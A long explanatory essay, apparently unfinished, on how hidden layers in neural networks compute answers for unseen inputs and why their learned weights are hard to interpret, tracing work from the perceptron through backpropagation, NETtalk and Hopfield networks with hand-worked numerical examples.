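# How hidden layers in neural networks respond to inputs they have never seen, and why their logic is hard to read

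## How a network turns pixels into an answer

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through many small arithmetic steps. In image recognition, the input list holds the brightness of each pixel, and the output list holds a score for each possible answer, such as "cat", "dog" or "the digit 7". The steps are arranged in layers, and the layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, a chapter of Michael Nielsen's online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, defines "hidden" as meaning only "not an input or an output". Anyone with a copy of the network can print out everything in a hidden layer.

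People use these networks because nobody knows how to write the rules by hand. Computers now recognise photographs of cats easily, but no programmer ever isolated the essence of "catness", as Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* (2025) points out. Instead, an automatic procedure sets the numbers inside the network using many example pictures, and the network then gives mostly sensible answers to new ones. This leaves open why the arithmetic carries over to new pictures at all, why it sometimes fails badly, and why the people who built the network have such trouble stating the reasons for any particular answer even though they can see every number inside it.

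### Units, weights and layers

The basic element of a network is the unit, often called a neuron by loose analogy with brain cells. A unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and one further number (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function. In hidden layers that function is now usually the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the unit's activation.

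Older networks, including Nielsen's, used the sigmoid instead, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any total to between 0 and 1. The curve is nearly flat at both ends, so when a total is very large or very negative, a small change in a weight has almost no effect, which slows training. *But what is a Neural Network?*, a lesson from the animated mathematics site 3Blue1Brown, gives this as the reason people moved to ReLU.

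The same lesson illustrates what one unit can do. Suppose a designer wants a unit that responds to a short horizontal edge at one spot in the image. If the pixels at that spot have positive weights and all others have zero, a large bright blob covering the spot would score just as well as an edge. So the designer puts negative weights on the pixels just above and below, which makes the total largest when the strip is bright and its surroundings are dark. The bias sets how strong the match with this pattern must be. With a bias of −10, the weighted sum has to exceed 10 before the unit becomes active to any real extent.

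A layer is a row of such units, all working on the same inputs with different weights. In symbols,

h = ReLU(Wx + b)

where x is the list of inputs, W is a grid of weights with one row for each unit, b is the list of biases, and h is the list of activations. ReLU acts on each entry separately. The next layer does the same thing with h in place of x, and so on up to the output. One run from the pixels to the output, during which the weights do not change, is a forward pass.

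The calculation is short to write down, but even a small network uses thousands of weights and biases. The 3Blue1Brown network for handwritten digits has 784 inputs (28 by 28 pixels), two hidden layers of 16 units and ten outputs, one per digit. Its answer is the digit with the highest output. This network has 13,002 weights and biases. A network for the same task in the textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* has a single hidden layer of 512 units and 407,050 weights and biases.

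### Why almost every image is new

Both networks use MNIST, the standard teaching collection of handwritten digits. In *THE MNIST DATABASE*, LeCun, Cortes and Burges divide it into a training set of 60,000 images and a test set of 10,000. The training procedure sets the weights using only the training set, so the test set can measure how the finished network handles new inputs. Nielsen notes that the training digits came from 250 people and the test digits from 250 others, so the test images are also in unfamiliar handwriting.

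The training and test sets were very unlikely to share an image by chance. Each image has 784 pixels, and each pixel takes one of 256 shades of grey, so there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. The universe has about 10⁷⁸ atoms. Nearly all of those images look like television static, but even the recognizable ones are too numerous to collect. If each of a hundred pixels along the edge of a single handwritten 3 can either keep its shade or go one shade darker, there are 2¹⁰⁰ versions of the image, or roughly 10³⁰, and a person would call every one of them the same 3.

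A network cannot work by looking pictures up, because there are too many possible pictures. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) gives the example of black-and-white photographs with a million pixels, each in one of 256 shades. An arbitrary rule for how likely a photograph is to show a cat would be a list of 256 to the power of one million probabilities, one for each possible photograph. Yet networks with thousands or millions of weights do the job quite well. For n pixels with v shades each, the table needs vⁿ entries, while the network needs roughly v × n numbers times a constant. The paper calls this a "swindle". A network of practical size can represent only a minute fraction of all conceivable rules, so it succeeds only if the rules people care about lie in that fraction. Lin and colleagues argue that they do, because physical processes produce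 the images, and such processes tend to be simple in ways that suit networks.

### Vertical bars on a 3 by 3 grid

A much smaller example shows the whole mechanism and can be worked out by hand. Each image is a three-by-three grid of pixels, each either white (0) or black (1), so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible images. The output should be "yes" for a vertical bar (one complete black column) and "no" for a horizontal bar (one complete black row).

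Try it first with no hidden layer. A single unit has nine weights, one for each pixel, and the score of an image is the sum of the weights on its black pixels. Suppose some choice of weights works, so that all three vertical bars score above a cut-off t and all three horizontal bars score t or less. Add up the scores of the three vertical bars. Between them the three columns cover every pixel exactly once, so the sum is simply the total of all nine weights; call it S. The three rows also cover every pixel exactly once, so their scores add up to S as well. But then S is greater than 3t, from the columns, and no greater than 3t, from the rows. No choice of weights can do that. (A bias changes nothing here, since it only shifts the cut-off.)

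In the lecture slides *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky apply the same counting argument to two different four-pixel patterns that slide across an image and wrap round at the edge. Across all positions, each pixel again turns up equally often in both patterns, so a single weighted sum can't tell them apart. A pixel always contributes the same amount to the sum, but whether a black pixel belongs to a column or a row depends entirely on its neighbours.

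Single sums can still be useful. On MNIST, a classifier with no hidden layer gets 12.0% of the test images wrong, according to the results table in LeCun's *MNIST handwritten digit database*. Handwritten digits are easier for single sums than bars are, because a 0 and a 1, for example, have ink in different places.

We can now add a hidden layer of three units, one for each column. Each unit has a weight of +1 on each of the three pixels in its column, −0.5 on each of the other six, and a bias of −1. The output unit adds the three activations, and the answer is "yes" if the total is above 0.75.

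| Image | Left unit | Middle unit | Right unit | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left column | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| Left column and one stray pixel | 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | yes |
| Left column with one pixel missing | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Any single row | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Left and middle columns | 3 − 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | yes |
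| All nine pixels | 3 − 3 − 1 = −1, so 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

Without the ReLU, negative totals would pass through and the network would output −3 for all 512 images. Each pixel would count +1 in one hidden unit and −0.5 in each of the other two, which cancels out, leaving only the three biases, which add up to −3. This is an extreme case, but any stack of layers without a non-linear step between them reduces to a single weighted sum, so the proof above applies to it. With the ReLU, a unit outputs zero when there is too much black outside its own column, so it can't lower the total of a unit whose bar is present.

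Each unit aggregates its inputs, adding many small contributions into one number that doesn't show where they came from. The network tolerates damage because no single pixel is indispensable, so a bar with one pixel missing still passes on the score of the two that remain. The same loss of detail makes the network answer "yes" to a bar two columns wide, although nobody wrote a rule to accept it. Each column scores 0.5, which is too low to pass alone, but together they score 1. Moving the cut-off can't cleanly fix this because the bar with a missing pixel also scores exactly 1, so a cut-off of 1.25 would reject both.

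Working through the remaining patterns turns up more of the same. In all, 78 of the 512 images get a "yes":

- the 3 clean bars
- 18 bars with one stray pixel
- 45 bars with two stray pixels
- 9 bars with one pixel missing
- the 3 images with two full columns

The group with two strays includes a plus sign, a capital T and a capital L. The design started from six images, three bars of each kind, which don't settle whether a plus sign counts as a vertical bar. The network still gives an answer for the plus sign and for the other 505 images outside those six, because it can compute its sums for any nine numbers. It has no separate procedure for unfamiliar images.

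There are 2⁵⁰⁶ ways, about 10¹⁵², to assign "yes" and "no" to the 506 remaining images and still get the original six right. Choosing three column units with these weights selected one of them. Some of its answers are what a person would want (the bar with a hole) and some are debatable (the plus sign), but all come from the same few additions. When a large network responds sensibly to a photograph from outside its training set, the response comes from the same kind of process, with far more sums.

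### Training

A person can choose the bar network's 34 numbers, including the output weights and the cut-off, in a few minutes, but nobody chooses 407,050 numbers by hand. Training instead starts from random weights, so the first answers are worthless. The procedure runs a forward pass on some training images and computes the loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the right ones. Backpropagation then works from the output back towards the input, using the chain rule for derivatives to find how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. The procedure adjusts each weight by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with more images.

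The procedure reduces a loss instead of the number of mistakes because, as Nielsen explains, most small changes to a weight leave the number of mistakes unchanged, so the count doesn't show which way to move the weight. The loss is smooth, so it falls slightly when the network scores an image of a 9 as a little less like an 8, even if its answer is still wrong.

*Feedforward Neural Networks* trains its network with five passes through the training set in batches of 128 images, or roughly 2,300 rounds of adjustment. The network then gets 98.4% of the training images and 97.0% of the test images right. That gap is strikingly small for a network with 407,050 adjustable numbers and only 60,000 training examples. After 15 more passes, test accuracy rises slightly to 97.7%, but the loss on the test set gets much worse. This can happen because the loss penalises confident errors heavily. The network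 makes fewer mistakes, but it assigns extreme probabilities to the wrong answers it still gives.

Nothing in this procedure mentions strokes, loops or corners. It doesn't even use the fact that some pixels are next to each other, as 3Blue1Brown points out in the follow-up lesson *Analyzing our neural network*. Someone could shuffle the 784 pixels into a random order, the same for every image, and a network of this plain type would train just as well. (Convolutional networks build the missing geometry in.)

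### Two things called feedback

The word "feedback" causes much confusion here because people use it for two largely unrelated mechanisms.

The first is the error signal in training, which carries information about the loss backwards through the layers and changes the weights. Nearly all neural networks depend on it, but only during training. Once the weights are fixed, an ordinary image classifier gets no signal about whether it was right. If it labels a photograph of a dog "cat" today, it will give the same photograph the same label tomorrow, with the same scores apart from rounding differences in the hardware.

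The second is the recurrent connection, which feeds a layer's activations back to itself or to an earlier layer while the network is running, with the weights fixed. Hinton and colleagues define a recurrent network as one where following the arrows in its wiring diagram can sometimes lead back to the start. A unit's output affects its own input only at a later moment, so the output doesn't have to exist before the input that produces it. A recurrent network is equivalent to a very deep ordinary one, with a hidden layer for each time step and the same weights in every layer. Activations from one moment influence the next, so the network can retain information about earlier inputs, which is useful for text or speech.

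Networks without such loops are called feedforward. Hinton and colleagues describe them as the most common type in practical use, and although those slides are more than a decade old, most image classifiers still have no recurrent connections. A typical classifier therefore has feedback in the first sense but not the second, while the hand-built bar network has neither kind.

### All the numbers and few of the reasons

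The bar network accepts a plus sign because the middle column is full and two stray pixels are not enough to cancel it. This is easy to explain because a person chose the weights with columns in mind. Trained weights are not chosen with any such intention, and *Feedforward Neural Networks* shows how much difference this makes even in a tiny network.

The task has three true-or-false inputs, x, y and z. The answer should copy y when x is true and copy z when x is false. By hand, two hidden units are enough. One computes ReLU(x + y − 1), which is 1 only when x and y are both true. The other computes ReLU(z − x), which is 1 only when z is true and x is false. The output is a "yes" if either is active. Then the chapter trains a network of the same shape on the same task, and one run ends with this:

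h₁ = ReLU(2.47x + 0.0000236y − 2.74z + 2.74)

h₂ = ReLU(3.62x + 4.01y + 0.228z − 3.84)

output = sigmoid(−4.42h₁ + 6.64h₂ + 4.95)

The network is right in all eight cases, to within 1%. With some patience, a reader can work out how. The constant 4.95 makes "yes" the default answer. The first hidden unit pushes the output down to "no" unless x is false and z is true. The second is large only when x and y are both true, and then it outweighs the first. Few people would design a network that computes the function this way, and another run can give quite different weights. According to the chapter, it is hard to explain why even this network works, and realistic problems have too many parameters for anyone even to try. The second claim underestimates what people will try, but it seems fair about reading weights one at a time.

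3Blue1Brown's digit network is the next size up. The lesson starts with the hope that the first hidden layer might respond to short edges, the second to loops and long lines, and the output layer to combinations of these. After training, the network classifies about 96% of new images correctly. But the weights into the first hidden layer, drawn as pictures, look almost random, with a few loose blobs and none of the edges. And when the input is random static, the network confidently classifies it as a 5 instead of spreading its scores over the ten digits. 3Blue1Brown attributes this largely to the narrow training, in which every image was a clean, centred digit and the loss never rewarded uncertainty. That plausibly explains why the network gave a confident answer, but not why the answer was 5. The only complete explanation available for that is the full list of sums the network computed.

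Modern language models have billions or even trillions of such numbers. Researchers can read them all and record the activation of every component for any input. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) compares this data to a perfect map of a brain with an electrode on every cell, which a neuroscientist would envy. Yet the data is of little help in predicting how the model will respond to the next prompt. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), researchers at the AI company Anthropic wrote that they understand the mathematics of a trained network exactly, since each unit only does simple arithmetic, but do not understand why that arithmetic results in the behaviour they observe.

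## Hidden units that learn, and the first attempts to read them (1958 to 1996)

The bar network worked because a person had picked a good hidden layer for it. Most early trainable networks had the same limitation. Training adjusted only the weights into the output, and designers chose everything before those weights by hand or set it at random.

### The perceptron

Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, described a machine whose hidden layer was wired at random and kept that wiring throughout training. The machine had a "retina" of light-sensitive points, each either on or off, and behind it a layer of middle units. Each middle unit received positive signals from some randomly chosen points and negative signals from others, and became active if the total reached a fixed threshold. The middle units drove a few response units, and training changed only how strongly they did so. In the simplest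 version, the experimenter forced the correct response while showing a picture, and every active middle unit that fed that response gained a little strength.

Rosenblatt, a psychologist, also worked out when such a machine would correctly classify a shape it had never seen. Suppose there are 1,000 middle units and any shape activates 100 of them, so two unrelated sets of 100 would share about 10. Training on one square strengthens the 100 units that respond to it. A new square, slightly shifted, might activate 30 of the same units, while a circle might activate only 5. The new square therefore gets more support for the response "square" than the circle does. The machine can classify new shapes if two shapes of the same class share more units than chance would produce, and two shapes of different classes share fewer. After long training, it is then as accurate on new shapes as on the training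 shapes. But if the experimenter sorts pictures of random dots arbitrarily into two groups, accuracy on new pictures stays at 50%.

The earliest work thus included a theory of how networks respond to new inputs, and that theory depended on wiring that training couldn't improve. Rosenblatt also found that the perceptron could learn to name an object, but that instructions about relations, such as "Name the object left of the square", were generally too hard for it.

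Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert found exact limits in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. One of their examples is parity, where the answer should be "yes" if the number of black pixels is odd. Suppose the image has n pixels, each middle unit looks at no more than m of them, and some choice of weights on the middle units gives the right answer for every image. Parity doesn't depend on where the black pixels are, so the weighted sum still works if we average it over every rearrangement of the pixels. The averaged sum depends only on the number of black pixels, k, and is a polynomial in k of degree at most m. It has to be below the cut-off at k = 0, above it at 1, below it at 2, and so on up to n. The polynomial therefore crosses the cut-off at least n times, so its degree is at least n. This means at least one middle unit must look at every pixel. Minsky and Papert also proved that, for deciding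 whether a figure is all in one piece, the number of pixels that some unit has to look at grows without limit as the image grows.

Perceptrons without a middle layer can't compute exclusive-or (XOR, which is "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on), though people often leave out the condition when they summarize this result. With one middle unit that is active when both inputs are on and has a weight of −2, the sum x + y − 2 × (both) gives the right answer in all four cases. The difficulty was that someone had to know which middle units to add.

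### Backpropagation

Training data specifies the right value for each output but not for the hidden units. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, got around this by calculating how a change in each hidden unit's activation would affect the loss. Seppo Linnainmaa had already published the underlying method in 1970, and the paper credits David Parker and Yann LeCun with independently finding variants. But the 1986 paper showed that hidden units trained this way could learn to represent something useful. It did not call the perceptron's middle-layer units "hidden units", because they learned nothing.

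The smallest example has one input, one hidden unit and one output unit. Both units use the sigmoid, as in the paper. The input is x = 1. The weight into the hidden unit is w = 2 and its bias is −2, so its total is 0 and its activation is h = 0.5. The weight from the hidden unit to the output is v = 4 and the output bias is −2, so the output total is also 0 and the output is y = 0.5. The right answer is d = 1, so the loss is ½(y − d)² = 0.125.

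How should w change? The chain rule breaks the question into steps, starting at the output:

1. The loss changes with the output at a rate of y − d = −0.5.
2. The output changes with its own total at a rate of y(1 − y) = 0.25, the slope of the sigmoid at that point. Multiplying gives −0.125.
3. The hidden activation enters that total through the weight v = 4, which gives −0.5.
4. The slope of the hidden unit's sigmoid is h(1 − h) = 0.25, which gives −0.125.
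5. The weight w multiplies an input of 1, which leaves −0.125.

In one line, the derivative of the loss with respect to w is

(y − d) × y(1 − y) × v × h(1 − h) × x = −0.125

The negative sign means that raising w lowers the loss. With a learning rate of 1, the update subtracts the derivative from w, so w goes from 2 to 2.125. Another forward pass gives an output of 0.531 and a loss of 0.110. The estimate from the derivative alone is 0.109, which is slightly off because the slopes change as w increases. A real training step updates v and the biases at the same time.

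If a hidden unit feeds several units in the next layer, step 3 adds up the contributions from all of them. The calculations for every earlier weight can reuse this sum, so a single backward pass yields the derivatives for the whole network with roughly as much computation as a forward pass. The alternative is to nudge each weight separately and run the network again, which would take 407,050 extra forward passes per update for the digit network with 512 hidden units. The weights also have to start at random values, because two hidden units with identical weights would receive identical updates and never come to do different jobs.

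Rumelhart and colleagues first tried the method on deciding whether a row of six on-or-off inputs is symmetrical about its middle, a task that needs a hidden layer. Two hidden units were enough. After 1,425 passes through all 64 possible rows, each hidden unit had weights of equal size and opposite sign on mirror-image inputs, so a symmetrical row cancelled out and left both units off. On each side of the middle, the weights were in the ratio 1:2:4. No two different half-rows give the same sum with those weights, so an asymmetrical row never cancels out, and one hidden unit comes on and switches off the "yes" output. This solution is much tidier than what most trained networks learn, and looks like one a person might well have designed. But the training set contained every possible row, so the experiment couldn't test how the network responds to new inputs.

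### Two family trees

The paper's other main experiment did, using two family trees of twelve people each, one English and one Italian, with the same structure. The network received a person and one of twelve relationships (father, wife, niece and so on) and had to output the relative. For example, "Colin" and "aunt" should activate the outputs for both of Colin's aunts. There are 104 such questions across the two trees. The experimenters trained the network on 100 of them and held back the other four.

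Each person had their own input unit and output unit, so nothing in the input indicated that Colin was English, young or related to anyone. The 24 person inputs fed six hidden units, and the 12 relationship inputs fed another six. A layer of 12 units combined the two groups and fed a layer of six, which fed the 24 outputs.

The *Nature* paper reports that the network got all four held-out questions right. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, describes two runs from different random weights, with four out of four right in one and three out of four in the other. An answer counted only if the correct output was above 0.5 and all the others were below it, so seven out of eight was not luck. The test was still very small, though, and the held-out questions were about people who appeared in many of the training questions.

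The weights show how the network did this. One of the six person units mostly separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle one, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Most of the units did not encode nationality, so each English person had nearly the same hidden activations as the Italian in the same position. Training on a question about one family therefore also changed the answer to the matching question about the other. Because of this overlap, the network slightly activated the corresponding person from the wrong family in all four test cases.

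Direct weights from inputs to outputs would have done badly here. Suppose one of the held-out questions asks for Colin's father. During training, Colin's input unit is never on when his father is the right answer, and is often on when the right answer is someone else. A method that relied on direct correlations would learn to count "Colin" as evidence against the correct answer.

None of the six person units encoded sex, which at first surprised Hinton. But each of the twelve relationships fixes the sex of the answer (an aunt is always a woman), so the sex of the first person adds no information. One of the relationship units encoded only the sex of the answer. This makes the interpretation of the other units more convincing, because the network learned the distinctions that helped with the task and left out one that people would consider obvious.

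Still, the conditions made the units easier to interpret. With only six units for 24 people, the network had little room to encode anything except shared properties. The experimenters also shrank every weight by 0.2% after each update, explicitly to make the weights easier to interpret, so that only the useful ones stayed large. The two papers describe only three of the six person units in any detail. Hinton wrote that explaining why the network generalised the way people would requires a general theory of how to generalise from examples, and that he knew of none.

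### What enough hidden units can do

The family-tree network had a hidden layer that suited its problem. Is there always one? In a longer account, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, argued informally that with enough hidden units and the right weights, a network can perform any mapping from inputs to outputs. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved precise versions, now known as the universal approximation theorem. Take any continuous function f on a bounded range of inputs, and any tolerance ε, however small. Then there is a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units whose output,

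v₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + v₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + v_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N),

stays within ε of f(x) for every input x in that range. Here σ is the sigmoid, N is the number of hidden units, w_i and b_i are the weights and bias of the i-th unit, and v_i is its weight to the output. Later versions cover ReLU and nearly every other non-linear function.

A cruder construction shows the same thing for on-or-off pixels. A network for the three-by-three bar problem can have 512 hidden units, one for each possible image. Each unit has a weight of +1 on the pixels that are black in its image and −1 on the others, and its bias is 1 minus the number of black pixels in that image. After the ReLU, the unit's activation is 1 for its own image and 0 for every other. The output weights can then assign "yes" or "no" to each image separately, so the network can compute any yes-or-no rule for these images. But it is just a look-up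 table, and one for photographs would be far too large.

The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, so on its own it explains very little about why neural networks work so well, although people sometimes cite it for that. It sets no practical limit on how many units the network needs, and it doesn't show that backpropagation will find the weights. It also doesn't explain how a network responds to new inputs. The 512-unit network can represent all 2⁵⁰⁶ rules that fit the six original bars, including the absurd ones, so sensible answers to new images must come from whatever makes training settle on some of these rules and avoid others.

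### Spreading a concept over many units

The researchers behind the family trees explained sensible answers to new cases by how a network represents things. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts two kinds of representation. In a local representation, each thing has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern of activation over many units, and each unit is part of the patterns for many things.

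Simple numbers can illustrate their example about apes and onions. Suppose that units A and B are active for every ape, and that each species also has its own unit, so a chimpanzee activates A, B and C while a gorilla activates A, B and D. An output for "likes onions" starts with all its weights at zero. Training it on the fact that chimpanzees like onions, with a target of 1, raises the weights from A, B and C to 1/3 each. The gorilla's score rises to 2/3, although the training included nothing about gorillas, because A and B now contribute 1/3 each.

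If we then add the facts that gibbons and orangutans do not like onions, each with a target of 0, and train on all three facts until they fit, the weights settle at 1/7 each for A and B, 5/7 for the chimpanzee's own unit, and −2/7 each for the gibbon's and the orangutan's. The gorilla's score falls to 2/7. The new facts suggest that liking onions is mostly specific to chimpanzees, so training shifts most of the weight to the chimpanzee's own unit. If each species had its own unit and shared none, the gorilla's score would have stayed at zero, and any generalisation would need an extra mechanism.

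All this depends on having the right patterns. If gorillas shared their active units with teapots, the same arithmetic would produce the false result that teapots like onions. The family trees experiment mattered because backpropagation chose the patterns, whereas earlier demonstrations had relied on the experimenter to choose suitable ones.

The same sharing makes individual units hard to name. A and B are easy to label only because the example defines them as "ape". Hinton and colleagues show that a network often does better with less specific units. For example, each unit might respond to a dot anywhere inside a circular zone, with many overlapping zones. Larger zones make each active unit a vaguer guide to the dot's position, but a moving dot then crosses more boundaries, so the set of active units changes more often and locates the dot more precisely. For a feature with k adjustable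 properties (position, angle, size and so on), the precision is proportional to n × rᵏ⁻¹, where n is the number of units and r is the radius of the zones. With six properties, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as precise.

This works only if few features are present at once, since otherwise their patterns run together. Superposition, a much later theory of features that share units, depends on a similar condition. If the argument is right, we should expect an efficient network to have vague units, and a search for one clear meaning per unit will often fail for that reason. According to the chapter, local representations are easier for a theorist to follow, but this sense of understanding can be an illusion if the network's behavior depends on the whole pattern.

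A small experiment in the chapter shows the sharing directly. A network with feedback connections (a Boltzmann machine) learned to link 20 three-letter words to random "meanings" through 20 middle units, and got 99.9% of its answers right. When the experimenters removed a single middle unit, several words typically became slightly less reliable. If each unit had stood for one word, each removal would have wiped out one word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced exactly the meaning of a different word.

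### NETtalk

English spelling was a larger and messier test. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, trained a network called NETtalk to turn letters into speech sounds. It took seven letters at a time and produced the sound of the middle one, using the other six as context. The network had 203 inputs, 80 hidden units and 26 outputs, with 18,629 adjustable numbers in all. The outputs represented stress and properties of the sound such as voicing and tongue position.

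One version trained on 1,024 words of a child's recorded speech. It got 95% of the sounds in those words right, and 78% in the next 439 words from the same child. Another version trained on the 1,000 most common words in a pocket dictionary. Its accuracy on those words levelled off at 82% with no hidden layer and reached 98% with 120 hidden units. Without further training, the network with 120 hidden units got 77% of the sounds right across the full dictionary of 20,012 words. These scores are for single sounds. If errors were independent, a network at 77% would get only about one six-letter word in five completely right, though that is still far more than it would get by guessing.

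Sejnowski and Rosenberg argued that their networks could not simply be storing the dictionary. Random changes to the weights of up to 0.5 in either direction had little effect, so each weight needed only about four bits of precision. At that precision, the standard 80-unit network held about 80,000 bits, while the dictionary contained nearly two million. The comparison is less decisive for the 1,000 common words, which would take about 100,000 bits at the same rate per word. The scores on new words are better evidence that the network had learned regularities.

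They then examined the hidden layer and found that about a fifth of its 80 units were strongly active for any given input. A few units were easy to describe, including one that responded only to vowels, but most took part in more than one regularity. So they looked at patterns of activation across the whole layer. The training words contained 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as "c" as in "cat" and "c" as in "city". For each pairing, they averaged each hidden unit's activation over all the times the pairing occurred, which gave 79 lists of 80 numbers. A clustering program then joined the most similar lists into groups, and those groups into larger ones, until it had built a tree.

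The top of the tree split vowels completely from consonants. Below that, vowels grouped mainly by letter, and consonants more by how similar they sounded. Two more networks, trained from different random starting weights, ended up with completely different weights but much the same tree. Sejnowski and Rosenberg could not match a hidden unit in one network with a unit that did the same job in another. They concluded that what the networks have in common lies in groups of units, not in single units or weights.

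The agreement among three networks is the strongest part of this result, since a clustering program will produce a tree from any data. But the vowel–consonant split is less of a discovery than the family-tree features. NETtalk's outputs already used different features for vowels (such as height) and consonants (such as stop or nasal), so two sounds with similar targets were likely to get similar hidden patterns. Averaging also hides whatever the units did with context, which the network needed to tell "gave" from "have". And the clustering shows which patterns are alike, but not whether the later layer used those groupings. Testing that would require altering the patterns and seeing which sounds changed.

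### Sonar echoes and decision trees

A smaller network offered a better chance of reading single units. Gorman and Sejnowski (1988), in *Learned classification of sonar targets using a massively parallel network*, trained networks to tell the echo of a metal cylinder from that of a similarly shaped rock. They used half of their 208 echoes for training. On the other half, a network with no hidden units got 73.1% right, while the best networks with a hidden layer got about 90%, a difference of about 18 echoes out of 104. In a companion paper, they traced some of the hidden units to specific features of the signal by examining the pattern of incoming weights.

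The meaning of a high activation also depends on how the hidden unit connects to the output layer, as Guerzhoy and Zhang (2018) point out in their lecture slides, *How Neural Networks See (Part 1)*. A unit that responds to a sharp rise in the echo might count towards "cylinder" or towards "rock" with the same incoming weights.

In 1996 Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published TREPAN, a method that treats a trained network as a black box. It ignores the hidden units and builds a decision tree, a branching list of questions, that imitates the network's answers. Programs that grow decision trees from data usually run short of examples, because every question divides the remaining ones into smaller groups. TREPAN avoids this by generating artificial inputs that fit the branch it is working on and using the network to label them. Its questions can take the form "are at least two of these three conditions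 true?", which suits networks because their units also add up partial evidence. It first extends the branches where doing so should most improve the tree's agreement with the network.

On Craven and Shavlik's test problems, the trees matched the networks' answers on roughly nine out of ten new cases and contained about ten questions each. A person can read a tree of that size in a minute, but could not read any of the networks that quickly. In the other tenth of cases, though, the tree explains an answer that the network did not give. Even where the answers match, the tree may reach them in a different way.

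A high agreement score can also be easy to get. The bar network answers "no" to 434 of its 512 possible images, so a tree with no questions that always answers "no" agrees with it 85% of the time, even though it leaves out the columns.

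## Networks with feedback loops (1982 to 2026)

In NETtalk and the sonar networks, each input passed through the layers once. A network with recurrent connections can process the same input many times, starting each round from the activations that the previous round produced. The activations for an unfamiliar input can therefore become more like those for inputs covered in training.

### A memory that repairs its input

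The simplest network with feedback loops has no layers. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) describes a memory that returns a complete entry when given part of it. If the memory holds the reference for a 1941 physics paper by Kramers and Wannier, then "Wannier, 1941" should retrieve the rest, and ideally so should the misspelling "Vannier".

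Every unit connects to every other unit, with the same weight in both directions, and each unit is in one of two states. (Hopfield used 1 and 0, but +1 and −1 make the arithmetic tidier.) To store some patterns, set the weight between units i and j to

w_ij = the sum of x_i × x_j over all the stored patterns,

where x_i is the state of unit i. The weight is positive if the two units mostly agree in the stored patterns and negative if they mostly differ. To recall a pattern, start the units in the states given by the input and update them one at a time, in random order. A unit adds up the states of the other units, each multiplied by its weight, and switches to +1 if the total is positive or −1 if it is negative.

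It isn't obvious that this ever stops. Hopfield proved that it does with a quantity called the energy,

E = −½ Σ w_ij x_i x_j,

where the sum covers every i and j that differ, so each pair counts twice. When unit i changes its state by Δx_i, the energy changes by −Δx_i times the unit's total. A unit only ever switches towards the sign of its total, so the energy falls with every switch. The network has a finite number of possible states, so it must end up in one that no update changes. The argument only works if the weights are the same in both directions.

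Take four units and store the pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1). The weight between units 1 and 2 is +1, the weight between units 3 and 4 is +1, and the other four weights are −1. The energy of the stored pattern is −6. Now flip the first unit, which gives (−1, +1, −1, −1) and raises the energy to 0. The next update depends on these totals:

| Unit | Current state | Total from the other three | New state |
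|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 + 1 + 1 = 1 | +1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | −1 |

Only unit 1's total doesn't match its state, so unit 1 switches back and the others stay as they are, whatever the order of the updates. This restores the stored pattern, although no step identifies which unit was wrong.

If we flip the first two units instead, all four are at −1. This state is equally far from the stored pattern and its mirror image, (−1, −1, +1, +1), which is also stable because reversing every unit leaves every product x_i × x_j unchanged. The network still settles into one of the two, but which one depends on which unit happens to update first. It ends at the stored pattern if unit 1 or 2 updates first, and at the mirror image if unit 3 or 4 does.

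A network of N units can hold only about 0.15N random patterns before recall breaks down, because the stored patterns interfere with one another. In simulations with 100 units, five patterns were almost always stable. With 15, about half settled into a state with fewer than five errors, and the rest settled into quite different states. When ten patterns are stored in 100 units that take the values 0 and 1, the pattern being recalled contributes 50 to a unit's total input, while the other nine add noise of typically about 21 in either direction. The noise outweighs the signal about 0.9% of the time, so all 100 units should be right with a probability of roughly 0.4. In the simulation, the probability was 0.6.

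Hopfield also started a network with 30 units and five stored patterns from random states. About 85% of these ended at a stored pattern or its mirror image, and another 10% ended in stable states with no obvious meaning. When the starting state differed from the nearest stored pattern in no more than five units, the network reached that pattern more than 90% of the time. The feedback loop therefore repairs inputs that resemble a stored pattern, but it also turns most random noise into one, much as the digit network in the 3Blue1Brown lesson classified static as a 5.

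### Hidden units in the loop

In a Hopfield network, every unit is part of the pattern, so the weights can only express relations between pairs of units. Suppose the network has to learn that an even number of three units are on, which allows the patterns 000, 011, 101 and 110. Any two of the units show all four combinations equally often, so the weights have no pairwise correlation to store. Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, added hidden units, which no input ever sets, so that the network could learn such rules.

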